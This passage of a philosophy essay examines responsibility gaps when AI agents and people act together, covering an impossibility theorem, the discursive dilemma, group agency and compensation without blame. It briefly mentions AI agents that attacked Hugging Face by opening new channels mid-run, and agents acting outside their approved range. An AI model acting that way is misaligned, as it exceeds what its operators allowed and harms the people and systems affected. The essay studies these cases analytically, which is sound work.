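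Real deployments often have the loops the theorem requires. A person who reads an agent's answer and gives it a new instruction forms a loop with that agent. The refund system has no loop, since each claim only moves forward, but it would have one if the decision agent learned from the supervisor's decisions. The agents that attacked Hugging Face fit the model less well, because they created new channels during the run and the model's channels are fixed.

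The autonomy condition is much harder to meet. Even in a loop of two, Λ must be above 0.5, so every AI agent in the loop must act outside the approved range more than half the time. If a refund agent did that, whoever kept it running would be the obvious person to blame. An agent could also score high by finding good options that no human would consider, as a chess program does, but few companies give agents that much freedom over important decisions.

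Tibebu and Shemtaga's examples are below the limit. In a hospital with three AI agents, Λ is 0.175. In a trading firm it is 0.621, just under the limit of 0.667. A government office has no loops. The trading firm crosses the limit only when they raise its agents' autonomy. They invented all these figures, as well as the 3,000 simulated systems they use to check the formula. They acknowledge that the simulations test only whether the model is consistent, and that somebody would have to measure autonomy in real deployments.

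The argument itself also has a problem, because its foreseeability condition would create gaps even without AI. If a drunk driver has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing someone on a journey and does so, the condition limits the driver's share of the responsibility to 0.1%. But people blame the driver for taking the risk, however unlikely the death was.

The second step of the proof is doubtful too. If an outcome occurs in 90% of runs, every member can expect it with about 90% confidence, however little they know about the agents. The derivation of the limit on foresight in Tibebu and Shemtaga's appendix includes the outcome's ordinary frequency, but the limit used in the theorem omits it. With a frequency of 90%, three members could each have a share of up to 0.9, so their shares could easily add up to 1.

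So the theorem gives little reason to expect gaps in present deployments. More interestingly, Tibebu and Shemtaga report that the impossibility disappears if it is enough that the group as a whole caused the outcome. This raises the question of whether a group can bear responsibility.

### A vote by two people and an AI agent

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that a failure can leave nobody responsible, partly because a group can reach conclusions that most of its members reject. Suppose two people and an AI agent decide on a refund together. The company pays only if the customer returned the goods (premise A) and the goods were faulty (premise B). The group decides each premise by majority vote.

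| Member | A: goods returned | B: goods faulty | Should the company pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second person | Yes | No | No |
| AI agent | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority accepts each premise, so the company pays, although only one member thinks it should. Pettit called this the discursive dilemma. If the payment is wrong, the first person can explain why they supported it. But if the first person and the AI agent had swapped votes, both people would have opposed the payment and only the AI agent would have supported it. Duijf and Van De Putte describe a version with three premises and three human members in which all three members oppose the result.

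Braham and van Hees reply that the members could have prevented the result by voting tactically. If the second person had voted "no" on premise A as well, a majority would have rejected it and there would have been no payment. If that option was open, the second person shares responsibility. Tactical voting is reasonable for politicians, but a refund reviewer who records that the goods never arrived, while believing that they did, is falsifying a record. A right to challenge the final result would give the reviewer an honest way to object.

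Duijf and Van De Putte prove that some other voting procedures can leave nobody responsible even where tactical voting is acceptable. Roughly, this can't happen if meeting a criterion never counts for a decision in some cases and against it in others. The refund rule satisfies this condition, because evidence that the goods were faulty can only help the customer.

### Whether the group can answer

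The dilemma shows that a group's decision can differ from its members' views. List needs a further argument to show that some groups are agents, because a coin toss can also produce a result that nobody wanted. He points out that social scientists explain the behaviour of firms and states by their goals and beliefs, and can't explain it well otherwise. He argues that if an explanation needs something, we have provisional grounds to think it exists.

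An advocate of functional explanation could reply that the account of the $5,000 refund used only roles, records and time limits, without attributing beliefs to the company as a whole. That is true of a single failure, but beliefs and goals become more useful for explaining a pattern, such as when a company keeps raising its quotas and ignoring complaints because it wants to cut costs.

Dogs are agents, but we don't blame them, so responsibility requires more than agency. List requires an agent to be able to make moral judgments and act on them, to have the information it needs, and to control its choice. A company with a working ethics committee can plausibly meet these conditions, and people can argue with it and demand reasons. He also warns against calling something responsible merely because nobody else is. We wouldn't blame a hurricane for damage just because no human caused it.

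List holds that the people in the group are still responsible for their own part in carrying out an action, authorising it or designing the organisation. The group is responsible for whatever their contributions don't account for.

List thinks that an AI system could in principle meet the same conditions, though he doesn't claim that any yet does. He would allow autonomous systems to make high-stakes decisions only if the systems meet those conditions or legal representatives take on full responsibility. *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* denies that an AI system could meet them even in principle, because a product of engineering can't have the kind of autonomy that responsibility requires. List answers a related worry by comparing designers to parents, who cause a child to exist but don't usually answer for what their adult children do. But a company chooses an agent's goals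 in far more detail than parents choose a child's, so the comparison excuses the company more than it should.

In *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible*, Storrs-Fox discusses the scandal in which Britain's National Health Service gave thousands of patients contaminated blood products. Each individual's share of the blame may be small, and he thinks only the state as a whole may be fully to blame. A group of people can understand that it has done wrong because its members can. A group with both human and AI members can too, but Storrs-Fox argues that it is to blame for a particular action only if its human members could apply that understanding to the action.

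Storrs-Fox argues that the human members may not form a group that can act, in which case they can't be blamed as a smaller group. The left-handed employees of a company, for example, have no goals and make no decisions as a group, and replacing all their right-handed colleagues with AI agents wouldn't change that.

The refund company's first system may not meet Storrs-Fox's condition. The supervisor had 72 seconds and couldn't see the customer's message, so it isn't clear that any human understanding could affect the $5,000 payment. A company might then escape blame for its actions by removing people from them. The best reply is that people made the decision to do so, and the company can be to blame for that decision and its foreseeable consequences. Storrs-Fox leaves the question of exactly which roles people must have to later work.

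Knudsen (2024), in *A Pluralist Approach to Joint Responsibility*, would allow more groups to be responsible. He observes that people also blame groups that lack some of the abilities of a fully formed agent. This is evidence about how people assign blame, but people also get angry at computers, so their anger alone doesn't show that its target deserves blame.

*Cognitive Integration for Hybrid Collective Agency* (2025) goes further, using a functionalist argument to treat the person and the AI as parts of one agent. Its three proposed criteria are that the parts work towards the same goals, contribute different abilities, and interact in a stable way. In its example of a flood rescue, drones assess the situation quickly while human operators supply moral judgment. The people and AI agents need not share any conscious experience.

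Critics object that this makes too many things part of an agent. A scholar who relies on Google while writing a paper doesn't make Google's servers part of her mind. Defenders reply that something is part of an agent only if it is inseparable from the system and indispensable to how the system processes information. That excludes the search engine, but it may also exclude the refund agents, which the company can replace within a day. Even if a rescue team is one agent, that establishes only that the team acted. To blame it for leaving someone behind, an investigator would still need to find that it knew about the person and could have helped.

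### The sceptics' reply

Other philosophers see no need to search for a group to blame. According to Tibebu and Shemtaga, Peter Königs doubts that responsibility gaps are a real problem, because he thinks existing institutions can handle the remaining uncertainty. Daniel Tigard denies that AI creates a gap at all and emphasises corrective responsibility, a forward-looking responsibility to put things right.

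The cases examined so far suggest that responsibility gaps are rare, as the sceptics claim. After both the Tempe crash and the Hugging Face attack, investigators found human decisions open to criticism. In the case of the $5,000 refund, managers had set the quota. There is a real gap only if the operators, designers and managers all took reasonable care, and investigators can't establish that by examining the operator alone.

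It is less clear that gaps are harmless. Society accepts many accidents that are nobody's fault, and a customer who soon gets her account back may not need someone to blame. But Tibebu and Shemtaga also mention John Danaher's "retribution gap", in which people want to punish someone for a serious harm but no one deserves punishment. After a death, they may blame whoever was nearest, as Elish describes. Existing practices can also fail, as the law did after the ferry disaster.

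### Compensation without blame

The victim may be owed compensation even if nobody is to blame, as under some of the laws described earlier. List suggests such strict liability for the owners or operators of AI systems, who could insure against the cost. Holding the refund company liable in this way is fair because it chose to use the agents and profits from them, while the customer did neither.

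One of List's reviewers suggested another route, through negligence law, in which courts compare conduct with an objective standard of reasonable care, regardless of how well the person could reason. A court might therefore find that an AI agent acted unreasonably, even if it has no grasp of morality, and make the company that uses it pay, much as an employer pays for an employee's mistake. The agent that ignored the receipt would probably fail to meet that standard.

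People who ask who is responsible want more than money. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, whom Tibebu and Shemtaga cite, distinguish gaps in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. The company can pay the customer and still owe her an explanation, and it has a duty to find out why the agent overlooked her receipt. If it learns the reason and changes nothing, it will be to blame when another customer loses an account the same way.
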